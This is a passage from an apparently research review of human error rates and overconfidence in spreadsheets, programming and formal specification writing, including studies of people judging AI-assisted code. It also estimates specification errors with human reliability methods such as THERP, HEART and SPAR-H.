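On the wall task, the experienced MBA students made errors about half as often as the inexperienced ones, but Panko reports that the differences between the groups were not significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because the experienced group was so small. The experiment would have needed more than 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real drop from 35 to 24 percent in the share of spreadsheets with errors.

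On the income forecast, spreadsheet experience hardly mattered. The 16 experienced students averaged 630 hours of spreadsheet work and did about as well as the other 33. The MBA students had a much lower cell error rate than the undergraduates, though their figure of 1.0 percent looks too low. The model answer had 42 cells, so if 57 percent of spreadsheets that size had at least one error, the cell error rate was at least 1.4 percent. That is still only a quarter of the undergraduates' rate.

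Knowledge of accounting probably explains much of this gap. Panko and Halverson had excluded accounting and finance majors from the undergraduate group. *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) reports that accounting and finance students working alone on the earlier forecasting task had a cell error rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for general business students. Panko designed the wall task to need almost no specialist knowledge, only simple sums about volume, wages and profit margins. On that task the inexperienced MBA students lost their advantage over the undergraduates. If greater care or ability alone had explained their better results on the forecast, they should have done better on the wall too. But the wall task was also easier in general, which may have hidden a difference, and the groups were not randomly assigned.

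Skill with the tool may matter little once people have the basics. In the first wall experiment, 72 undergraduates rated their own spreadsheet expertise, and those who made errors rated themselves no lower than those who didn't.

Studies that included only experienced people show that experience doesn't eliminate errors, but they can't show how much it helps. The nine people in Brown and Gould's experiment were all experienced developers, yet 63 percent of the 27 spreadsheets they built had errors. Later writers, such as Thorne and Ball (2008), often quote only the figure that excludes omissions, 44 percent. The experiment included no novices for comparison, and error rates from different experiments can't usefully be compared. For example, the highest cell error rate in Panko's list, 21 percent, came from experienced developers, but it includes errors that they had no chance to correct.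 For *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, Floyd and Pyun (1987) filmed 14 experienced users entering and modifying spreadsheets and recorded more than 450 errors, or about eight per person per task, but Powell and colleagues point out that developers correct most such errors immediately.

### Finding errors

Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to look for up to two planted errors in each of six small spreadsheets. On average they found about 55 percent of the errors, although the errors were simple and conspicuous. The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the students, but were no faster. Spreadsheet experts were faster than novices, but no better at finding errors in formulas, where one would expect their skill to help most. People with both kinds of expertise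 found the most errors in the least time.

Panko summarises this experiment as showing that spreadsheet experience had no effect on the number of errors found. That may be right for formula errors, but it leaves out the benefit of domain knowledge.

A later experiment found that experienced people did better on formulas as well. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) compared 13 professionals from industry with 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals' correction rate for formula errors was 16 to 25 percent higher than the students'. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that the professionals took 28 minutes on average and the students 36. The overall difference in errors found was far too large to be chance. But the professionals found 17 percent of clerical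 and minor errors and the students 11 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

The students were studying accounting and finance, so lack of subject knowledge is a less likely explanation than usual. But the professionals had more practice with spreadsheets and more years of work, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The safest reading of both experiments is that experience makes people faster and sometimes modestly better at finding errors, though even the experienced users in Anderson's study missed most of them.

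### Does experience at most halve the error rate?

Panko argues that inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and rarely more than that. He says error rates fall at first with experience but soon level off, while other aspects of performance, such as speed, can keep improving. He supports the ratio with five studies published between 1975 and 1993 and a handbook of human reliability whose multipliers for experience are no higher than two.

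The error rates on the wall task, 2.1 and 1.1 percent, fit this ratio almost exactly, and the two groups of MBA students on the income forecast differed by less. The evidence for a floor on the error rate is weaker. The handbook's multipliers only separate people with less than six months' practice from people with more, so we can't tell from them whether someone with ten years' practice makes fewer errors than someone with one.

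Individual programmers' error rates differ by much more than a factor of two. Among Humphrey's developers, who had learned to record their own defects, the best tenth made about a quarter as many defects per line as the average, and the best hundredth made less than a tenth as many. These groups are based on results rather than experience, so the figures don't contradict the claim that experience halves the average error rate. But they make it hard to believe that everyone has the same minimum error rate of about half the average.

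Some of that spread may come from record-keeping, since a developer who misses defects or doesn't write them down appears to make fewer than one who records them all. Chance probably explains little of it, because if a developer wrote 1,000 lines over the course at the average rate of 121 defects per 1,000 lines, random variation would typically change the count by only about 11.

Even an exceptional author needs someone to check the work. The best 1 percent of programmers make 11.2 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, if defects are independent, 100 unchecked lines have a 68 percent chance of containing at least one. Panko's ratio would allow an error rate to be halved from 2 to 1 percent, but this would lower the chance of an error in 100 elements only from 87 to 63 percent.

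### Working practice

The best evidence that some people do far better than the usual error rates comes from the small consulting company in the Dartmouth audits, where five developers produced five spreadsheets with no errors. If each spreadsheet had only the overall 36 percent chance of being error-free, the chance that all five from a given organisation were error-free would be about 0.6 percent, and the chance of this happening in at least one of the five organisations would be about 3 percent.

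A company that averaged 0.6 errors per spreadsheet would still have a 5 percent chance of producing five spreadsheets without errors. But even 0.6 is only about an eighth of the average for all 25. The five spreadsheets may have been smaller or simpler than the others, which would make the company look better than it was.

Powell and colleagues describe the company's employees as highly educated and its culture as one that demands excellence. Its spreadsheets were well documented and easy to understand. Education alone seems unlikely to explain this, because the college in the same study produced both error-free spreadsheets and the two worst. People also didn't consistently take more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where the worst result of a mistake would have been inconvenient shifts. A financial firm's spreadsheets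 for calculating billions of dollars in tax liabilities were complicated and prone to error.

When the researchers asked developers what kept them from building better spreadsheets, the most common answer was time pressure. Others mentioned changing requirements, a lack of testing, and designs that had grown without a plan or been inherited from an earlier spreadsheet. Some mentioned a lack of knowledge or skill, but an organisation can change most of the other obstacles without hiring different people.

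Experiments also suggest that working practice affects the error rate. On the income forecast, undergraduates in groups of four made errors in 1.9 percent of cells, compared with 5.6 percent for those working alone. That is a larger improvement than spreadsheet experience produced among the MBA students on either task. The groups were better at preventing omissions than mechanical errors, because the other members were often looking away when the person at the keyboard made a mechanical error.

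### Trained users of a specification language

Z is a specification language based on set theory and logic. A Z specification typically describes an operation by relating the system's state before the operation to its state afterwards. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with a total of 120 people who knew Z. Most were university staff, with some students and software professionals. The participants had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and 110 had studied formal logic. They worked unsupervised and without time pressure.

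In one task, a nuclear reactor check followed the rule that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the operation reports a status other than OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to choose what this implied about the temperature. It implies nothing, because the status could be something other than OK for another reason. But in everyday speech, people often take "if" to mean "only if", and many would conclude that the cooler was too hot. Up to 45 percent of participants made this mistake on some tasks of this form.

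The experiment on "if" tested four forms of inference. For each form, the table gives an example using the reactor rule, the share of wrong answers on all tasks of that form, and the error rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts for realistic material.

| Known fact | What follows | Wrong answers | Novice | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler too hot | Status not OK | 2% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
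| Cooler not too hot | Nothing | 15% | 19% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Status OK | Cooler not too hot | 17% | 21% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Status not OK | Nothing | 27% | 35% | 8.6% | 8.5% |

The published list of results swaps the 15 and 27 percent figures. This is almost certainly a mistake, because reasoning from "status not OK" is the hardest in both the discussion and the model.

People with more years of Z did better (a correlation of 0.41), as did those who rated themselves more expert (0.45). In the model, novices make four to six times as many errors as proficient users, well above Panko's ratio of two to one. But proficient users and experts hardly differ, which supports the idea that most of the benefit of experience comes early. Part of the gap may exist because people who find Z difficult stop using it. The model is also crude. It accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in answers and classifies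 88 percent of them correctly, while predicting that every answer is correct would be right about 85 percent of the time.

These participants were reading specifications, and error rates may differ for writing them. But an author has to read a formula to check it, and many of the mistakes follow common patterns. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot conclude in *Conditional reasoning in language and logic* (1997) that everyday errors with "if" can carry over into formal logic, and they reach a similar conclusion about "all" and "some" in their report *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997). In one task of a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. A second reader with the same habit will misread the formula in the same way, and Vinter and colleagues warn that a project team may overlook such errors in peer review.

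Wording can matter as much as expertise. Vinter (1998) found in *Evaluating formal specifications* that reasoning depended on features of the text, such as realistic content and negation, as well as on the reader's experience. Vinter and colleagues describe a missile specification with the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss". Someone who knows that the report was a hit has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at the target. The model predicts that 4.4 percent of experts and 21 percent of novices would fail to do so. If the rule instead reads "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target", which means the same thing when hit and miss are the only possible reports, the predicted failure rates fall to 0.5 and 2.9 percent, so a novice reading the second version should do better than an expert reading the first.

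## How well can authors judge whether their own work is correct?

Authors usually decide for themselves when to stop checking, so a specification gets less checking if its author is too sure of it. If people who say they are 90 percent sure are right only half the time, an organisation can allow for that by discounting their stated confidence. But if authors are just as sure of their wrong work as of their right work, their confidence can't help the organisation decide which work to check again.

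### Spreadsheet developers

Brown and Gould asked their nine experienced developers how confident they were in the spreadsheets they had built. The average answer was "quite confident", although all nine had made at least one error. Panko points out that "quite confident" was four on a five-point scale, so it may mean only moderate confidence. Davies and Ikin found high confidence when they audited 19 spreadsheets in use, only five of which had no faults.

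He therefore asked students in the slow-cooker experiment to finish their income forecasts and then estimate the chance that they had made an error.

| | Average estimate | Median estimate | Actual share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 students working alone | 18% | 10% | 86% |
| 15 groups of three | 13% | 5% | 27% |

The students working alone estimated their chances of making an error. By those estimates, about six of their 35 spreadsheets would have contained errors, but 30 did. Panko later showed one class these results and asked those who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet. Well over half raised their hands.

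The evidence about the groups is weaker than Panko's significance test suggests. He reports a highly significant difference between 13 and 27 percent, but his test treats the 27 percent as exact, although it comes from four of 15 groups. If the true rate were 13 percent, 15 groups would still produce four or more faulty spreadsheets about one time in eight. The groups did much better than the individuals but were only slightly more confident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls only a little as a task gets harder, so people are most overconfident about difficult work.

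In a second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, the bid for a wall and a harder version of the forecast. Before starting, 28 of them read in bold type that 80 percent of earlier students had made errors on the forecast and 40 percent on the wall. The table gives the students' average estimates of the chance of an error, before and after building.

| Task | Group | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual share with errors |
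|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No warning | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Forecast | Warning | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | No warning | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Wall | Warning | 53% | 34% | 46% |

After finishing, the unwarned students thought they were equally likely to have made errors on the two tasks, though far more of them had made errors on the forecast. The warning cut the gap between estimated and actual error rates on the forecast from 55 percentage points to 16. On the wall task, most of the warning's effect on confidence had worn off by the end. Building the spreadsheets made the students' estimates less accurate. Across both groups and both tasks, the average estimate of the chance of error fell from 49 to 38 percent during the work, while about 63 percent of the spreadsheets had errors.

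More of the warned students also got both spreadsheets right (seven of 28, compared with two of the other 27). Panko gives a significance level of 0.04, but that is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* reports that feedback, in a later experiment by Justin Goo, reduced overconfidence somewhat but had no significant effect on errors. The evidence that information about errors makes people less confident is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

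Some of the overconfidence may come from bad arithmetic. Panko also asked the students in the second experiment for the chance of an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5 percent, several times the real rate. If each cell had a 12.5 percent chance of error, a forecast with 42 cells would have a 99.6 percent chance of containing one. The students therefore overestimated the risk in each cell but still underestimated it for the whole forecast. Appearance also affects confidence. In a 1996 study, Reithel and colleagues showed people four spreadsheets, short and long versions that were either well or poorly formatted. People were much more confident in the long, well-formatted one than in the other three, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

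### Programmers and AI assistants

Early research suggested that AI assistants make programmers overconfident. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022), people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

Later work suggests that programmers misjudge security with or without an AI assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers who did some security tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and some without it. Although they knew that the researchers would assess security, none of them wrote a fully secure program with or without Copilot, and many did not realise this. Copilot made no significant difference to how they rated their own work.

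Confidence is sometimes informative. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), participants gave their solutions one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale 82 percent of the time for correctness, but 58 percent for security. On one problem, participants without Copilot were less sure than those with it that their code was secure, and their code did tend to be less secure.

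*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether writing a fuller specification improves people's judgement. Seventy-two people who had studied requirements engineering each wrote a Python program with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, now an old model. One task was to suggest free meeting times within "typical working hours", which the instructions did not define. Each participant wrote at least five tests, confirmed that the program passed them, and predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests.

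In Onagh and Nayebi's study, participants who did not have to spell out the program's obligations overestimated its correctness by about 23 percentage points. Those who had to list constraints, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and tie-breaking rules before starting wrote programs that failed 47 percent fewer hidden tests, but they underestimated their results by about 22 points. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but the average prediction was nearly as far off as in the first group. The error was in the safer direction, since an author who is too doubtful will keep checking. Writing out the unusual cases may have reminded people how much could go wrong. Some of the first group's overconfidence may also reflect disagreement about what the program should do, because the hidden tests covered plausible rules that the instructions never stated.

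An experiment on assertions is closer to formal specification. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if some condition is false, and a postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers each read ten functions with AI-written postconditions and judge whether each postcondition was correct. One function returns the distinct values that two lists share. Its wrong postcondition looks plausible, but it requires a shared value to appear twice in the result if that value appears twice in the first list.

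The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about four out of five for both. Plain English comments did not help overall. Inaccurate comments made judgements less accurate than good comments did, yet people who saw them were more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). An author who checks a formula by reading an English description of it, whoever wrote the description, runs the same risk.

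### Why errors go unnoticed

Panko's explanation is that people get feedback only on the errors they catch. A developer who makes ten errors and corrects six remembers only those six, so their record of correcting errors seems perfect to them. In his paper on the warning experiment, Panko adds that developers who skip thorough testing finish sooner and avoid tedious work, which rewards them for taking the risk.

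Several findings fit this account. Allwood found that many of the errors his statistics students missed had aroused no suspicion. The students caught many others only because they paused to look over recent work for no particular reason. In a ship simulator, skilled officers regularly came dangerously close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill when they avoided a collision. The rise in confidence as Panko's students built their spreadsheets could have the same cause. But they might also have felt relieved to finish a task that had looked difficult, and the experiment did not test whether those who caught more errors became more confident.

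Research on feedback itself provides better evidence. Panko cites an experiment in which people answered many questions, learned after each one whether they were right, and gradually became less overconfident. In another, people lost their overconfidence after feedback on five deceptively difficult problems. Expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, have confidence that matches their results well. Blackjack dealers, who have no reason to study the outcome of each deal, judge the odds at blackjack no better than anyone else. Players and dealers differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would not show that feedback improves judgement, but it is consistent with the experiments.

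Authors get little of the missing feedback from rereading their own work. In the first wall experiment, Panko gave students 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and asked them to check their own spreadsheets. Of the 19 students whose spreadsheets were wrong, only three fixed them completely, and 12 changed nothing. The students with correct spreadsheets also changed nothing. An unchanged spreadsheet therefore still had about a 27 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 38 percent before the check. The students' stated confidence also didn't indicate which of them had made errors.

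People who write formal specifications probably get even less feedback than programmers. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head. If a lack of feedback causes overconfidence, specification writers should be especially prone to it.

### Judging whether a specification guarantees success

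Researchers often say that people can easily interpret formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers on temporal logic that made such claims, but none had tested the claims on anyone except the papers' own authors. Siu's team ran an experiment with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to temporal logic. For instance, an STL formula can require a robot to keep its speed below a given value for ten seconds and reach a charging point within 30.

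Sixty-two adults took part, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. After practice questions with feedback, each person saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for blue's movements. The participant had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, and could choose one of three answers:

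| Answer | Correct when |
|---|---|
| Valid | Every plan that satisfies the specification wins |
| Invalid: no plan | No plan can satisfy the specification |
| Invalid: possible loss | Some plan satisfies the specification but lets blue lose |

Suppose a specification requires blue to fetch the flag and bring it home but does not require blue to avoid a red player on the way. Many plans that satisfy the specification will win, but a plan that runs into the red player will not, so the right answer is "possible loss".

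Participants answered 45 percent of the cases correctly on average. Random guessing among the three options would have scored 33 percent, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid. But the score understates how well participants could tell valid specifications from invalid ones, because they got no credit for rejecting an invalid specification for the wrong reason.

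Participants' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about twice what luck alone would produce over 30 questions. People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28. Participants rated their own knowledge, and Siu and colleagues lowered some of the ratings after reading their explanations, since a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

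Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Most preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. Length and nesting also made no significant difference, although all the specifications were fairly short.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they also tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of checking whether every permitted plan would win. For safety, this tendency is worse than wrongly rejecting valid specifications, because it leads people to approve specifications that permit failure.

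Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the part of Greenman and colleagues' study in which people judged whether a single run satisfied an LTL formula. Those participants, who had all studied or used LTL and had only two answers to choose from, did better. But in one round, when the run violated the formula, their right answers did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones.

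After each STL case, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were more confident when right than when wrong, but the difference, though statistically significant, was only 0.09 standard deviations. If confidence follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 52 or 53 times in 100. Among the 13 people familiar with formal methods, confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though the group was too small to rule out a slight difference. Their higher confidence was partly justified because they scored better, but it was not useful for identifying which of their answers were wrong.

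The participants were new to this game and checking specifications they had not written. An author knows what a specification is for, which should make some errors easier to see. But knowing the intended meaning also makes it easy to read that meaning into a formula that lacks it.

### What confidence is worth as evidence

A person's judgement that a clause is correct is useful evidence only if people accept correct clauses more often than incorrect ones. The programmers in the postcondition experiment accepted 74 percent of the correct postconditions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. Suppose someone with the same record reads a clause that has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 1.4 percent if the reader accepts the clause and rises only to 3.7 percent if the reader rejects it. The reader's stated confidence would barely change either figure, since Kaufman and colleagues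 found that confidence was about equally high for correct and incorrect postconditions.

An author's approval of their own clause may be even weaker evidence that it is correct, if the misunderstanding that produced the clause also affects the rereading. Authors could learn more from a record of their past errors. Panko reports that programmers who keep one, using Humphrey's method, are typically shocked by what it contains.

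Other people's error rates can be a better guide than an author's own opinion. Panko told the warned students that earlier students had gone wrong 80 percent of the time on the forecast and 40 percent on the wall. Among the students who were not given these figures, 85 percent made errors on the forecast and 52 percent on the wall, but after finishing they had estimated their own chances of error at 30 and 31 percent.

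## Can human reliability analysis predict specification errors?

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to estimate human error rates before any errors have occurred. They use human reliability analysis, which grew out of 1950s studies of errors with aircraft weapons systems. An analyst splits a job into tasks, gives each one a human error probability (the estimated chance that a person fails at it), and then adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress and lack of time. If this approach worked for specifications, an organisation could estimate an author's error rate from a description of the job.

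In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kelly and Boring (2009) estimate that people ordinarily make errors in 0.1 to 1 percent of attempts. That is lower than Panko's 1 to 5 percent for writing and coding, probably because many operator tasks are as simple as turning a switch.

### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, has historically been the most widely used method. Its main reference is Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft that became a final edition in 1983. The data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, with expert estimates to fill the gaps. An analyst works as follows:

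1. Split the job into subtasks and find the closest match for each in the handbook's tables.
2. Read off the nominal error probability.
3. Multiply it to allow for stress and experience.
4. Adjust it if success or failure at one subtask affects the next.
5. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to failure.
6. Change the doubtful values to see how much the answer moves.

Each nominal probability comes with an error factor. Dividing the probability by this factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th. A probability of 1 percent with an error factor of 3 therefore has a range of about 0.3 to 3 percent. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains that these ranges rest on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

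Bell and Swain estimate how likely control-room operators are to fail in their response to a small leak of reactor coolant. An operator who follows a long written procedure with no boxes to tick has a 1 percent chance of omitting a given step. Stress doubles this to 2 percent. A second operator would fail to catch the omission about half the time, which leaves roughly 1 percent. Nine errors could make the response fail, and together they give a failure probability of 8.2 percent. Allowing for an alarm that reminds the operators of one step lowers this to 7.3 percent.

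The doubling comes from a table of multipliers in the handbook, most of which Panko reprints:

| Stress | Type of task | Skilled | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×2 |
| Very low | Dynamic | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |

A step-by-step task follows a set procedure, while a dynamic task requires people to make decisions or keep track of several things at once. Writing a specification is closer to a dynamic task. If a skilled author normally gets 2 percent of clauses wrong, the table implies 10 percent under moderately high stress, and 20 percent for a novice under the same stress. Stress therefore raises the error rate more than inexperience does in this table, but the multipliers do not come from data on people writing logic.

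Some of the handbook's tasks resemble parts of writing a specification. Choosing the wrong control from a group of similar ones identified only by labels, which has a nominal probability of 0.3 percent, is a little like writing `belt_speed` for `arm_speed`. Omitting a step from a long procedure is a little like skipping an item in a list of requirements. Logic errors are harder to match, because most of the handbook's values are for people following rules. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making.

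### HEART and SPAR-H

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, in 1985. It needs no detailed breakdown of the job. The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then decides which of 38 "error-producing conditions" apply. The formula is:

`P = G × [(E₁ − 1) × W₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × W₂ + 1] × …`

*G* is the nominal probability, *E* is the most that a condition can multiply it by, and *W* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect is present. A calculated probability above 1 counts as 1. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. If the analyst sets *W* to 0.1 for time pressure, the error probability is multiplied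 by (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1, or 2.

These are some of HEART's original nominal values:

| Generic task | Nominal probability |
|---|---|
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 9% |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 2% |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
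| Task that fits none of the other descriptions | 3% |

Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other items for evidence on the multipliers and found 180 papers that met their standards. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. They also kept a multiplier if they found no new evidence against it, so the unchanged multipliers are not necessarily supported by new evidence.

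The NRC uses a simplified relative of THERP called SPAR-H. Its analysts separate diagnosis, which means working out what is happening or what to do, from action, which means doing it. Diagnosis starts at 1 percent and action at 0.1 percent. The analyst multiplies each by eight factors and adds the two results. Kelly and Boring's worksheets allow these multipliers for a plant at full power:

| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
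|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Equipment and displays | 0.5 to 50 | 0.5 to 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 |

Failure is certain if there is too little time to do the task or if the person is unfit for duty. With three or more unfavourable factors, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1, so the analyst uses another formula, in which *N* is the starting probability and *M* is the product of all the multipliers:

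`P = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]`

Under this rule, worse conditions can lower the predicted probability of error. If someone with little experience has barely enough time for a diagnosis, each condition multiplies the probability by 10, raising it from 1 percent to 100 percent. Adding high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, brings the number of unfavourable factors to three, so the second formula applies and the probability falls to 67 percent.

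SPAR-H took its starting probabilities and some of its multipliers from THERP, and experts estimated others. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

### One requirement under two methods

Suppose an author with two years' experience of temporal logic has to translate "every request is eventually granted". In good conditions, the author has enough time and no interruptions. In busy conditions, the author is under some time pressure and is frequently interrupted.

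Under HEART, the translation is most like a complex task that needs comprehension and skill, but an analyst might call it routine for someone who writes such formulas every day. If the analyst gives time pressure a weight of 0.1 and distraction a weight of 0.5 for the busy author, these conditions multiply the error probability by 2 and 2.5, or by 5 in total.

Under SPAR-H, deciding what the sentence means is diagnosis, and then writing the formula is action. Busy conditions count as high stress, which multiplies the error probability by 2. The analyst also has to decide whether the author's time is adequate or barely adequate, and a rating of barely adequate multiplies the probability by another 10.

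| Method and judgement | Good conditions | Busy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HEART, complex task | 16% | 80% |
| HEART, routine task | 2% | 10% |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis and action, adequate time | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis and action, barely adequate time | – | 22% |
| SPAR-H, action only, adequate time | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In good conditions, the most natural reading of HEART gives a 16 percent chance of an error in this clause, and the most natural reading of SPAR-H gives 1.1 percent, about a 15-fold difference. For ten independent clauses like this one, the chance of at least one error would be 83 percent under HEART and 10 percent under SPAR-H. The prediction from spreadsheets and code, a few errors per 100 clauses, falls between the two. Neither method can confirm or refute that prediction, and only a count of errors in real formulas can show which estimate is closer.

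A strict analyst could get a much higher estimate from SPAR-H, because its worksheets multiply the probability of error by 50 if people have no written procedure. Few authors have a procedure for deciding what an English sentence means. If that counts as a missing procedure, the estimate in good conditions rises from 1.1 to 55 percent, which is implausibly high for an experienced author and such a short sentence. The multiplier makes sense for a nuclear operator who has lost the instructions for an emergency, but not for work that people normally do without instructions.

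SPAR-H also doesn't require the analyst to split a task into parts, so the elevator requirement with five nested "untils" starts at the same 1.1 percent as the request formula. Rating it highly complex raises the estimate only to 5.5 percent. THERP, which splits a job into subtasks, would distinguish the two formulas better if its handbook had suitable values for choosing and nesting operators.

Analysts face similar choices in nuclear work. Kohlhepp (2005) identified thirteen areas where they must use judgement, including the choice of method, the level of stress and which part of an action counts as thinking. In *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, Laumann and Rasmussen reviewed the use of SPAR-H in the petroleum industry and called for new definitions of the factors.

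### How well the methods predict

The largest tests compare the methods' predictions with how real operators perform in a simulator. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported the pilot phase of the International HRA Empirical Study, and the NRC (2011) published the second phase. The simulated accidents included steam-generator tube ruptures. Bell and Williams cite this research among several studies that they say found HEART's results "broadly correlate with known data" and offer insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods. Kelly and Boring judge that THERP performs at least as well in validation as any other technique.

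Both assessments could be true even if the methods' probability estimates were far off. A method that ranks hard tasks above easy ones can correlate well with the data even if all its estimates are ten times too high. THERP could be as good as the other methods and still be inaccurate, if they are all poor. Williams is also not a neutral judge of HEART, having invented it.

Simulators are poorly suited to measuring low probabilities. If a task has a 1 percent chance of failure, there is only an 18 percent chance that any of 20 crews will fail. If all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Simulator studies can therefore show that a method badly underestimates the failure rate on a difficult task, but they can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

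Training records provide more data. One NRC study used the exams that operators take to keep their qualifications. Operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1 percent. Examiners applied ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all 45 failures. One of the study's two tests compared the average prediction with the actual failure rate. This comparison can show whether a method predicts too few or too many failures overall, but a method could pass it without identifying which tasks people are likely to fail.

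The NRC developed a newer family of methods, called IDHEAS, partly to reduce differences between analysts. The basic arithmetic isn't settled either, since the NRC has paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to review the technical basis for how one IDHEAS method applies its factors.

Human reliability analysis seems to be rarely applied to requirements, programming or formal specification. Bell and Williams list uses of HEART in healthcare, rail, aviation, nuclear power, the process industries and offshore engineering. Their closest example to writing a specification is an analysis of data-entry errors in radiotherapy, where the task is mostly to copy values correctly. The NRC warns that even in the nuclear industry, many conventional methods lack the data to support their use with emerging technologies such as digital controls.

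The methods are therefore more useful for comparing the conditions under which people write specifications than for predicting their error rates. HEART's multipliers suggest that relieving severe time pressure would prevent many more errors than relieving boredom. This comparison could help a manager decide what to fix first, even if the nominal probability is wrong.

### Rereading and independent checks

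THERP's treatment of dependence is easier to apply to specifications, because it concerns how one failure affects the next and not what the task is. Suppose a checker working independently would miss an error with probability *P*. If the checker depends in some way on the person who made the error, the chance of missing it is higher. THERP has five levels of dependence, and SPAR-H uses the same formulas:

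| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | If *P* = 1% | If *P* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 1% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 6% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 15% | 49% |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 51% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

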